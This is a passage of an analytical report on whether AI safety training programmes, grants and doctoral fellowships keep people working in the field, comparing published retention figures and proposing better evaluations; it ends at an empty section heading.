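MATS is very selective, which could explain much of its retention rate. Applicants submit written answers and take a reasoning test, and those in its largely experimental track may also take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. Mentors then interview applicants, set them further tests and rank the ones they would like to work with. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, says in his introduction to the interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that, in practice, applicants need some tangible research output to get in.

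Ryan Kidd, MATS's chief executive, has said that the programme accepts about 15% of applicants, and that many of those it rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. If even the rejected applicants are this qualified, many of those admitted would presumably have stayed in the field without MATS.

Alumni's own answers support the same conclusion, though less strongly than critics suggest. In the 2024 survey, 30% would have been willing to take part without a stipend. MATS also asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done that winter instead. 24% might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% might have done it with one, and 21% might have worked at a technology company on something else. Because scholars could choose more than one answer, the total share who might have done alignment research is between 24% and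 37%.

Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, emphasises the 30% figure in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* She argues that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have gone into alignment research anyway, so MATS may be mistaking the effect of its selection for the effect of its training. She is right to worry about this, but the 30% is only modest evidence for it. Fellows who would have come unpaid wanted what MATS offered, but they might not have been able to find a mentor, collaborators and a first publication elsewhere.

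Most alumni thought they had gained something from MATS. Of those surveyed in 2024, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" is a very weak claim. Some said that MATS had brought a publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. One former fellow found the experience slightly negative, felt out of place in the AI safety community afterwards and became less involved, but wondered whether this was a useful realisation.

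In defence of MATS, Kidd says it exists mainly to help people become AI safety researchers sooner, and much less to recruit people who would otherwise have done something else. Training a researcher takes a long time, many drop out, and good mentors are scarce. Without MATS, he says, most fellows would apply for funding, move to a city with other AI safety researchers and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

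If he is right, retention is a poor measure of what MATS achieves. Suppose that, of 100 fellows, 80 would be working on AI safety three years later with or without the programme, and that MATS gets each of the 80 there six months sooner. MATS would have added 40 years of work to the field, but a comparison of retention rates after three years would show no effect. An evaluator would have to record when people started their first AI safety job as well as whether they still had one later.

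### The missing comparison

Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. She still considered MATS one of the most transparent of the 17, and it was one of only two to give a response rate for the survey behind its claims.

She proposes using old application scores and public career records to compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. For MATS, that is too early to measure persistence. Offers for the winter 2027 programme went out in November 2026, so the outcome would be measured in May 2028. A fellow with a 12-month extension would have stopped receiving a stipend only about a month before. The 18 months should instead be counted from the end of the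 extension, and from the same calendar date for the matching rejected applicants.

MATS's admissions process also complicates the comparison, because final offers depend on how mentors and applicants rank each other, so there may be no single cutoff score. An evaluator could instead compare applicants whom the same mentor ranked just above and just below the last person admitted. Some of those below will become fellows later, since MATS encourages them to reapply and routinely accepts people who have applied several times. The comparison would then measure the effect of getting in now rather than later or never, as in the study of narrowly rejected NIH applicants.

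Kidd raised several objections when another commenter on Thomas-Walters's article suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. He thinks AI may match human abilities across the board within a few years, so a weaker cohort would be a significant loss. He also said that mentors volunteer their time and wouldn't accept fellows they hadn't chosen. The most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long time to wait.

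These are reasonable objections to randomising, especially the one about mentors. They are weak objections to the study Thomas-Walters proposed because, as she replied, it would use past cohorts. Researchers could already study the outcomes of people who applied in 2022 or 2023. MATS would need their consent or another legal basis for using their application data, and somebody would have to look up what a few hundred people now do.

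A comparison near the cut-off would still miss part of what MATS cares about. Marius Hobbhahn, a fellow in winter 2022–23, says that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he runs, would almost certainly not exist without the programme. If most of the benefit comes from a few fellows like him, who may have been far from the cut-off, the average difference between applicants just above and just below it could be small even though the programme was well worth funding. But exceptional applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, as Thomas-Walters replied when a commenter raised this point.

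Better evidence may already exist. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but published none of them. He also said in 2026 that MATS was updating its own analysis. He did not say whether any of this work follows rejected applicants.

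## What happened to participants in other training programmes

Published figures for other AI safety training programmes range from about 5% to about 80%, and one programme advertises 90%. These figures measure different things, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean that a programme lost more people. The 5% is an estimate of the share of participants who joined the field because of a programme, while the 80% is the share of alumni who work in it for any reason. AI Safety Camp has a figure of each kind.

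### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into teams, which spend a few weeks on a research project with a mentor's help. Its organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess it, and Holton and Yagudin published the results in 2024. They had survey answers from 24 people, about 10% of all participants. Because so few people responded, they also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps.

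Of the 101 participants, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Their final estimate was 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

This shows roughly how many people the camp brought into AI safety research, but very little about how long they stayed. One later paper was enough for someone to be counted, but unpublished safety work at a company was not. Excluding experienced researchers probably makes the estimate too low, because some of them may also have needed the camp. But, as Holton and Yagudin point out, the camp attracts people who already care about AI safety, so some of the eight might have gone into the research without it.

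The survey gives something closer to a retention rate. Of the 24 respondents, 17 (71%) had a job or a side project in AI safety, and one said they had left the field. But the other 225 of the 249 participants didn't respond, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. Four respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

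Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. They disclosed this and said that Sam Holton had investigated independently, though they and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. The assessment also uses Leech as its example of a typical researcher among those who called the camp pivotal. Bias could have helped the camp most in the decision about which of the 21 people to keep, since keeping five more would have raised the rate to 13%. But the conflict of interest probably had little effect on the result, because Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed, and 5 to 10% is not a flattering rate. Thomas-Walters found in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that AI Safety Camp was the only one of 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

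Holton and Yagudin estimate that the camp would cost $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, assuming 100 participants a year. The lower figure is based on the organisers' smallest proposed budget ($60,000) and 5% of participants becoming researchers, and the higher figure on the largest budget ($300,000) and 10%. This pairing implies that a better-funded camp would produce twice as many new researchers. Without that assumption, the cost could be anywhere from $6,000 to $60,000. Long-Term Future Fund grants to people learning AI safety research averaged $53,000 a year, so the camp still looks fairly cheap. But Holton and Yagudin count anyone with one publication as a new researcher. If half of these researchers left within a few years, the cost for each one who stayed would double.

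### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

BlueDot Impact has published a follow-up of its 2022 alignment course, which cost about £440 per student to run. It offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. It judged from their CVs, career plans and answers about past experience that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, it surveyed everyone and searched for their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts. It found that 123 of the 342 (36%, though BlueDot reports 37%) were working on AI safety about full time.

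BlueDot's rate may be too low because the 342 people it counted may include some who never turned up. It had no reliable record of who attended in 2022 or did the reading. If a fifth of the 342 never turned up, and none of those people work in the field, the rate among those who took the course would be 45%. However, BlueDot defined the work loosely, looking for signs that it was "AI safety-motivated".

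The increase from 18 to 123 has no comparison group. Many participants would probably have moved towards the field anyway, since they had applied for a course on AI alignment and ChatGPT came out before BlueDot checked on them. BlueDot could compare them with the 108 applicants it rejected, but those were presumably mostly the weakest, since the course accepted three quarters of applicants.

BlueDot divided the 105 newcomers by what they had written in their applications. Eighty-five already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, but it counts all of them in its conclusion. Twenty is 6% of the 342 students, which is within the 5 to 10% for AI Safety Camp. At £440 per student, the course cost about £7,500 for each additional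 person in the field.

The agreement between the two programmes is encouraging, but both estimates depend on somebody's judgement of what people would otherwise have done. Some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety on their own, and some of the 85 might have failed to find a way into the field. Jamie Bernardi, who helped to run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because they are already interested, so the organisers will never know which later steps a course caused. A comparison group could still show the average effect, though not the effect on any one person.

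Both estimates also leave out the people who would have taken the jobs instead. As Thomas-Walters argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, placing someone in a job adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. She cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. With that many candidates, employers will often have a good second choice for a junior post.

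BlueDot's more recent figures are harder to interpret. It now advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters criticises this claim for having no definition, denominator or method. According to 80,000 Hours' totals for all of BlueDot's courses, about 14% of participants have full-time jobs in the field. Many participants will have finished too recently to have changed jobs, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the courses have become worse.

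### Alumni of nine fellowships

For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships. He chose programmes that could lead directly to a job. About a third of the participants were from MATS. The next largest groups were from the fellowships of GovAI, which works on AI governance, and ERA, a research programme in Cambridge. Around 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

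Clay describes the 80% figure as a rough indication. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and then judging for himself whether each job counted. In a reply to a reader, he estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. That group could include lawyers, policy staff and security engineers, so the estimate doesn't show how many people went into capabilities work.

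The bigger problem is that Clay could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is a third to a half of all alumni. For example, he found 218 MATS fellows, while MATS counted 446. If he found half of all alumni and 80% of those were in the field, the rate for all alumni could be from 40% to 90%, depending on how many of the others were too. If he found a third, it could be from 27% to 93%.

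One reader suggested that people who leave AI safety may drop the fellowship from their profile because it means little to their new employers. Senior people in the field may also remove it to avoid messages from strangers, but the reader thought this less likely. The reader seems right, which would make the 80% figure too high. Including current fellows would change the figure much less. If they made up a tenth of the profiles and Clay counted all of them as working in the field, the rate for people who had finished would be about 78%.

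### When the next job is another fellowship

Of the 647 fellows, 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship before and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. Clay counts 139 people with at least one other fellowship, which implies that 13 did one both before and after. ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another programme afterwards (20.2%) as to have done one before (9.5%). Among MATS fellows, 15.1% had already done another programme and only 6.9% went on to one. These figures are probably underestimates, since Clay thinks people are less likely to list the less competitive programmes on LinkedIn.

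Clay thought this many repeats looked inefficient. A reader compared them to undergraduates doing several internships, and added that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. Another reader wondered how many fellows come back mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant.

A second fellowship counts as persistence if we measure from the end of the first funding, but fellowships and other temporary awards should be counted separately from permanent jobs. Programmes don't always do this. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship in London, lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places where its 129 alumni have gone on to work.

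Counting people on a second fellowship as working in AI safety can't change Clay's result very much. Even if all 72 people who did a second fellowship were on it when he checked, and he counted them all, 69% of the 647 would still have been in the field in some other way. The real effect must be smaller, because some of the 72 will have finished their second fellowship and found a job. But the 69% would include people living on individual research grants, who are no more secure than fellows.

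Adding up the programmes' totals would overstate how many people they had brought into the field, because several programmes can count the same person as a success. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme, and nine who had moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp. Programmes can also take credit for the same organisation. Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, while AI Safety Camp's organisers, in a list that Holton and Yagudin reproduce, claim two of Apollo's founders and four of its other staff. Both claims may be fair, since a person can need two programmes.

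### Newer programmes and missing denominators

The programmes with the highest reported rates give the least detail about them. LASR Labs, a 13-week programme in London, told applicants in 2026 that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but didn't say how many alumni it had. Constellation reports on its *Astra Fellowship* page that over 80% of the first cohort are in full-time AI safety roles. A rate for one cohort is more useful than an average over several years, but Constellation doesn't give the size of the cohort or the date it checked. Both programmes may have excellent results, but in a cohort of 15, for example, one person would change the rate by almost seven points.

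Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR and supports university groups, published a count of former participants in full-time safety jobs, not a rate. An AI agent searched for these people, and Kairos staff checked each one. They found around 80 at organisations that met what Kairos calls a relatively high bar. Kairos considers this a conservative estimate, but does not give the total number of people who had been through its programmes. SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round, so the share of participants who take such jobs could be quite low even if the programme is good value.

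ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page names 27 of its more than 200 fellows. ERA chose them because they work on risks from advanced AI, so the page can't be used to estimate what share of all fellows do. At least one entry is also out of date. It lists an alumna at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but her longer profile higher up the page gives her current employer as Microsoft.

Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full time on AI safety. It said in an earlier job advertisement that over 40% had received a full-time offer. Some fellows may have turned the offer down, and the two figures may cover different cohorts. The 35% is a minimum for the share who stayed in AI safety, because Anthropic says many other fellows went to work on safety elsewhere. The company counts more than 200 participants since early 2025, but that total probably includes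 people who haven't finished.

Two programmes report how many participants their figures cover. Talos, which concentrates on placing its fellows in jobs, claimed a 70% placement rate in a donation appeal, or 58 of 83 alumni. Thomas-Walters quotes the figure without saying what the 58 are doing. ARENA, a technical course lasting four to five weeks, surveyed all 29 participants in its early 2026 programme. Four were in a recruitment process for a technical safety job, and another 24 were applying or planning to. The last person already worked on alignment part time and didn't want to do so full time. ARENA asked them on the final day, so it learned what they intended to do but not whether they would stay in the field. Few MATS scholars with similar plans had found a technical safety job five months after their extension.

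### Why the rates differ so much

| Programme | Entry stage | Published rate | Denominator | What counts | Time of follow-up | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, tracking | Short projects for newcomers | 8%, given as 5–10% | 101 participants | New publication and a plausible career change | Varied by camp | Careers and publications checked by Holton and Yagudin |
| AI Safety Camp, survey | Short projects for newcomers | 71% | 24 respondents, out of 249 participants | Job or side project in AI safety | Varied by camp | Survey |
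| BlueDot, 2022 | Introductory course | 36% | 342 people offered a place | About full-time work on AI safety | About two years after admission | Online profiles and survey |
| Nine fellowships | Last step before a job | About 80% | 647 profiles, including current fellows | Clay's judgement of the job | Varied by person | LinkedIn |
| Talos | Fellowship aimed at job placement | 70% | 83 alumni | Unclear | Unclear | Donation appeal |
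| ARENA, early 2026 | Technical training | 14% | 29 participants | Being in a recruitment process | Last day of the course | Survey |

The lowest rates are far below the others mostly because the evaluators counted different things. AI Safety Camp's 8% and BlueDot's 6% are estimates of the share of participants who work on AI safety because of the programme. The share who work on AI safety for any reason is 71% for AI Safety Camp and 36% for BlueDot. The 71% is higher partly because it includes side projects, and probably also because people still interested in AI safety were more likely to answer the survey.

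BlueDot's 36% and Clay's 80% are both shares of participants working in the field, so the gap between them needs a different explanation. BlueDot included everyone it had offered a place, while Clay included only people who advertised their fellowship. If the alumni missing from Clay's sample work in AI safety at BlueDot's rate of 36%, the overall rate for the nine fellowships would be 51 to 58%, depending on whether he found a third or a half of their alumni. The difference in who was included would then explain at least half of the gap. BlueDot also counted people as working in the field only if they did so roughly full-time, which may explain some of the rest.

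Selection probably explains much of what remains. BlueDot accepted 76% of applicants in 2022, and a reader of Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* recalled that the camp accepted 80% in 2018. ARENA had about 370 applications for 30 places in its latest round, and one of its main criteria was how likely applicants were to pursue AI safety. Late-stage fellowships also have higher rates because some people lose interest before they would apply. Someone who loses interest after an introductory course lowers BlueDot's rate but not MATS's, because they never apply to MATS.

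A later follow-up could raise or lower the rates. BlueDot's students mostly started outside the field, so a later check gives more of them time to find a job and may raise the rate. Fellows at the last step before a job are already doing the work, so a later check gives them more time to leave. Clay suggests using his dataset to calculate how many alumni still work in AI safety one, two and three years after their fellowship. He has offered access to people who want to try, and they could do much of it without another survey because LinkedIn profiles usually include dates.

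## What academics did after their first alignment grants

Career profiles soon show whether people who finish a training programme have stayed in AI safety, but judging this for professors takes years of papers, students and new grants. The longest such record comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. In 2015 FLI ran the first grant competition for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and the last awards from that round ended in about 2018.

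### The first grant competition

Elon Musk paid for most of the programme with a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. About 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 37 awards, of which 32 were for research projects, four for conferences and education, and one for a research centre. These total $6.7 million, though FLI has also given totals of $6.5 million and $7.1 million.

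*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that FLI planned to fund the teams for up to three years, with most projects starting by September 2015. A three-year project would therefore have ended in autumn 2018, and FLI was still paying for some of the research that year.

The grants were small, averaging about $149,000 for each of the 32 research projects over the whole period. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing, and it suspected that the pressure on budgets was one reason so few winning projects dealt with deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. A recipient who stuck closely to a 2015 proposal might therefore have missed much of what AI safety researchers later worked on.

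### The review at eighteen months

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in April 2017, 18 months after the projects began. By FLI's count, recipients had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. That is little more than one paper per award, which is reasonable for that length of time.

Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risks, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought another nine were unlikely to have happened without the grants and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

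Open Philanthropy was less sure that the other awards had changed anything. Eight went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. It said much the same about at least some of the six policy and strategy projects. If the two groups don't overlap, up to 14 of the 37 awards may have funded work that would have happened without them.

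Eight projects were below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, so they are the best evidence of what its money achieved. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But the recipients had good reason to sound positive in those reports, because FLI was paying them a year at a time and intended to keep funding only the successful projects.

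Dewey was also close to the programme. He had helped FLI run the competition and, with Stuart Russell and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had written the research priorities behind it, published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI's staff read the review before publication, but it was still fairly candid. Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the money but was less confident that it had been worth his time.

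The review couldn't test whether researchers kept working on AI safety after their grants ended, because a three-year project was only halfway through. It could still examine whether the grants had changed what people worked on. Open Philanthropy worried that some recipients were simply continuing their old research, and the budgets make that plausible. Projects received about $60,000 a year on average, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student, so a professor could hardly have used it to redirect a laboratory.

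FLI required annual progress reports only while the funding lasted. Neither funder appears to have published an evaluation since the awards ended. No one seems to have measured how much of the recipients' change of topic outlasted their grants, although enough time has passed to do so and most of their papers are public.

### Nick Bostrom and the Oxford centre

Without an evaluation, the best available evidence is what individual recipients did. The six people with the largest awards, including two who tied for fifth, received 43% of the money. Because these six were chosen by award size, the share of them who stayed in AI safety would be a poor estimate for the other 31 recipients.

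The largest award by far, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, for a centre on AI policy run jointly with Cambridge. Bostrom was already working in the field before the grant. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, and had written *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. The grant let him expand, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that his institute would become the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI.

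The new centre hired Jan Leike and Miles Brundage, according to *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits*, from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2016 the institute released three academic papers on AI strategy, and Brundage helped organise a workshop with Cambridge on how criminals and other bad actors might use AI. Leike later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which ran the fast grants of 2023. By August 2018 the institute also housed a Centre for the Governance of AI. That month, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research agenda for the subject.

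Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute outlived the award by about five and a half years, closing on 16 April 2024. By the institute's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, warns in the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that his history is not unbiased. In a statement quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Oxford thanked the researchers and said it expected others at the university to continue working in the area, but gave no reason for the closure.

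On this account, the institute closed because of a dispute with its university, and a larger grant would not have saved it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began there, became independent, as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* notes, and now runs one of the fellowships in Clay's survey of alumni. An evaluator who checked only whether the host institute still existed would miss both the spin-off and the people the centre had hired.

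### Stuart Russell and follow-on funding

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, received $342,727. He too was committed to AI safety before the award, having co-written the research priorities. But he did a great deal in the first year (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*). He and his colleagues published a mathematical model of a robot that tries to do what a person wants but has to learn what that is from the person's behaviour. A second paper used the model to show that a robot that is unsure of its goal has a reason to let people switch it off.

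Russell also taught a new graduate course on the subject to about 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates, who then met weekly. That summer Open Philanthropy gave him more than $5.5 million, 16 times the FLI award, to set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

The work continued well after 2018. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, June 2020), a long report co-written by a researcher at the centre, covers the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. In 2022 Russell was co-supervising a doctoral student who studied how to align AI systems with human values. At least three other students who won Open Philanthropy fellowships that year had interned or done research at his centre.

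Russell is therefore the clearest case of persistence among the six, both individually and as the head of a group. FLI's influence on this is much harder to judge. From 2016 he had far more money from Open Philanthropy, so his case isn't evidence of what would have happened if the money had stopped. FLI's grant may have helped him win the larger one, but Open Philanthropy had been involved in the 2015 competition and already knew his work.

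### Four recipients with thinner records

Benja Fallenstein received $250,000 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit already working on alignment. In the proposal, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reproduces in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the applicants twice offered to "continue our preliminary efforts". The grant was a sensible use of the money, but it funded existing work. FLI's records do not cover Fallenstein's career after the award, and even a long later career in alignment would not show that such grants keep newcomers in the field.

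Academics from mainstream AI are a better test. Stefano Ermon of Stanford also won $250,000, to develop ways for systems such as self-driving cars to reason about uncertainty with guaranteed accuracy. This would count as reliability research under many definitions. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave him another $100,000 for a project on value alignment, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019). By 2019 he was co-supervising a student who worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

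Ermon seems to have moved closer to alignment over those years. But FLI's second competition paid for projects of up to three years from September 2018, so FLI may have funded him until 2021. His work in 2019 therefore cannot show what he would choose to study without FLI's money.

Percy Liang, also at Stanford, received $255,160 for research on detecting when AI systems are about to fail. In 2018 he was supervising a student who wanted to make machine learning provably reliable under attack, and in 2022 he was co-supervising another who hoped to bring machine reasoning closer to human reasoning. This is only weak evidence that his interest in reliability lasted. Both students had won fellowships from a funder looking for people concerned about AI's long-term effects, and his other students may have been working on something different.

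Francesca Rossi, then at the University of Padova, won $275,000 from FLI to build safety constraints and ethical principles into systems that make collective decisions. She later became IBM's global leader for AI ethics. Whether she kept working on AI safety depends on whether ethics counts as part of it. Silva, who separates the two, would probably count much of her work as ethics, possibly including the work FLI funded.

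Choosing cases by grant size also leaves out some recipients of smaller awards who clearly continued. Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford when FLI gave him $88,050 for a summer programme. By 2021 he was advising three Open Philanthropy fellows at Berkeley. Owain Evans of Oxford, who had received $227,212 to study how AI could learn human preferences, won another $225,000 from FLI in 2018.

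Only two of the ten winners in 2018, Evans and Ermon, had also led a project in 2015. The other 35 project leaders from 2015 may still have been interested. FLI had only $2 million to give away in 2018, and 181 teams asked for $47 million, so most of those who wanted to continue would have been turned down or not have bothered to apply.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students directly in 2018. Each fellow received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, and tuition and fees every year through the fifth year of the PhD, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Fellows could work on any topic in AI. Open Philanthropy chose them partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects and planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

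| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost | Fellows whose biography mentions alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1.2 million | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2.3 million | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2.3 million | 1 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1.3 million | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not stated | $1.8 million | 7 |

The five classes had 41 fellows and cost about $9 million, or roughly $220,000 per fellow. For 2021, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* gives a total of four fellows and $1.0 million but describes five people. The table uses the figures from Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. FLI paid half the cost for five of the 2022 fellows.

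The last column counts fellows whose biography on Open Philanthropy's website used any form of the word "align" to describe their research. None of the first seven fellows' biographies did. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists students working on safe robot learning and on the inner workings of neural networks, but also Noam Brown, who had built the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker. By 2022, most fellows described their work as alignment in some sense. Some of the change may only reflect vocabulary, since the word became much more common in those years.

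A retention rate would be misleading for the early classes because many of those fellows weren't working on AI safety when they won the award, and the terms did not require them to start. More useful measures would be how many had started working on safety by the end of the fellowship and how many of those were still doing so a few years later.

The fellowships can also end years apart, even within a class. Adam Gleave was in the fifth year of his PhD when he joined the 2022 class. Two of his classmates were about to start theirs at Berkeley, so their fifth year ends in 2027 and Open Philanthropy may still be paying them. For most members of the first three classes, the fellowship should have ended at least a year ago.

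Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published a list of where the fellows went, but a few of their careers are well known. Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which does safety research, and Dan Hendrycks, from the 2020 class, co-founded the Center for AI Safety. Aidan Gomez, from the 2019 class, co-founded Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, and Brown joined OpenAI, where he worked on models that reason at length before they answer. These four are famous because they started organizations or produced striking results, so we can infer little from them about the other 37.

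According to the later announcements, Chris Maddison, a doctoral student in the 2018 class of fellows, was co-supervising a student at Toronto who won a fellowship in 2020. However, neither his biography nor the student's mentions alignment.

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists no class after 2022. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has run fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs since 2021, but it says in *Fellowships* that it will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme. FLI says its fellows have joined leading institutions but gives no numbers. Open Philanthropy's programme had only 41 fellows, so someone could probably trace all of them in a few days.

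### Why paying a student may have different effects

A doctorate largely determines what a young researcher knows how to do. Students who spend five years on alignment learn its methods, meet the people who work on it and publish papers that help them get their next alignment job. Professors who win a small grant already have a reputation in another subject, and their students and other funders expect them to continue with it. FLI's typical project, at $60,000 a year, could not fully fund one student, whereas Open Philanthropy's fellowship covered everything the student needed.

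Professors who leave AI safety will probably do so gradually, but students are most likely to leave when they graduate. At that point, an AI company may well offer them a much higher salary to do something else. Students who stay after that may have 35 or 40 years of work ahead of them, more than most professors have.

A committed professor can spread the subject faster than a fellow can. Russell's course reached about 20 doctoral students in the first year of his award, while a fellow usually has to finish a PhD and find an academic post before supervising anyone. A course or research group can also continue when its members leave, whereas a fellowship pays for one person, who will probably take the expertise elsewhere after graduating.

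The strongest reason for doubt about doctoral fellowships is that many of these students would have done a PhD in AI anyway. Most were at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Oxford, where strong students can often find other support, and *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) invited applications from students who already had funding. For students who would have done the PhD anyway, the main benefits would have been the company of other fellows and the freedom to choose a topic without depending on a supervisor's grant. That freedom could let students move into AI safety or out of it.

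Open Philanthropy could find out how much the fellowship mattered by following up with applicants it narrowly rejected. It received more than 1,100 applications for the first four classes and accepted 30 people, so it must have turned down many strong candidates with similar interests.

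## What targeted grants did to research topics in other sciences

No AI safety funder appears to have published a follow-up of its rejected applicants. Funders in biomedicine, engineering and energy have made far more grants, and researchers have used those funders' records to study what happens when a funder sets the topic. Most of this research compares targeted calls, in which the funder chooses the subject, with open grants. It covers scientists who already had careers in other subjects, so it is more relevant to professors who take an alignment grant than to newcomers who join a training programme.

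### The price of a change of topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research topics. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues targeted calls for applications on subjects it considers neglected. Myers compared scientists' earlier papers with the text of each call and looked at who applied. His data covered roughly 140,000 scientists and more than 20 million scientist-call pairs. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to any given call.

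Scientists applied mainly to funding calls close to their existing work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call raised the chance of applying by about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. A bigger budget also attracted applicants, but it mattered much less.

According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. In an online appendix, Myers shows how small such a move is with the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys, and an average one would be a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency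 virus, also in rhesus monkeys. The virologist would need the fourfold increase to be as willing to do the average project as the very similar one.

Part of the cost is equipment, since a single instrument in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000. Scientists also have specialised knowledge and prefer some subjects to others. But Myers found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

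The same difficulties give scientists a reason to return to their old topics after a grant ends. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, studied nearly a million biomedical papers and found that a paper was more likely to be among the most cited 5% if its team had more experience with the topic. Professors keep their experience with an old topic while working on a new one, so after a three-year grant they may still do their most successful work on the old one. Alnor's finding is only a correlation, and earlier studies that Alnor reviews disagree about whether scientists who change topic get fewer citations.

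Alnor measured the experience of the whole team, which suggests that a professor can switch to a new subject more easily by using the grant to hire a postdoc who already knows it. But if the postdoc leaves when the money runs out, the team loses most of its experience in the subject.

### How far researchers went back

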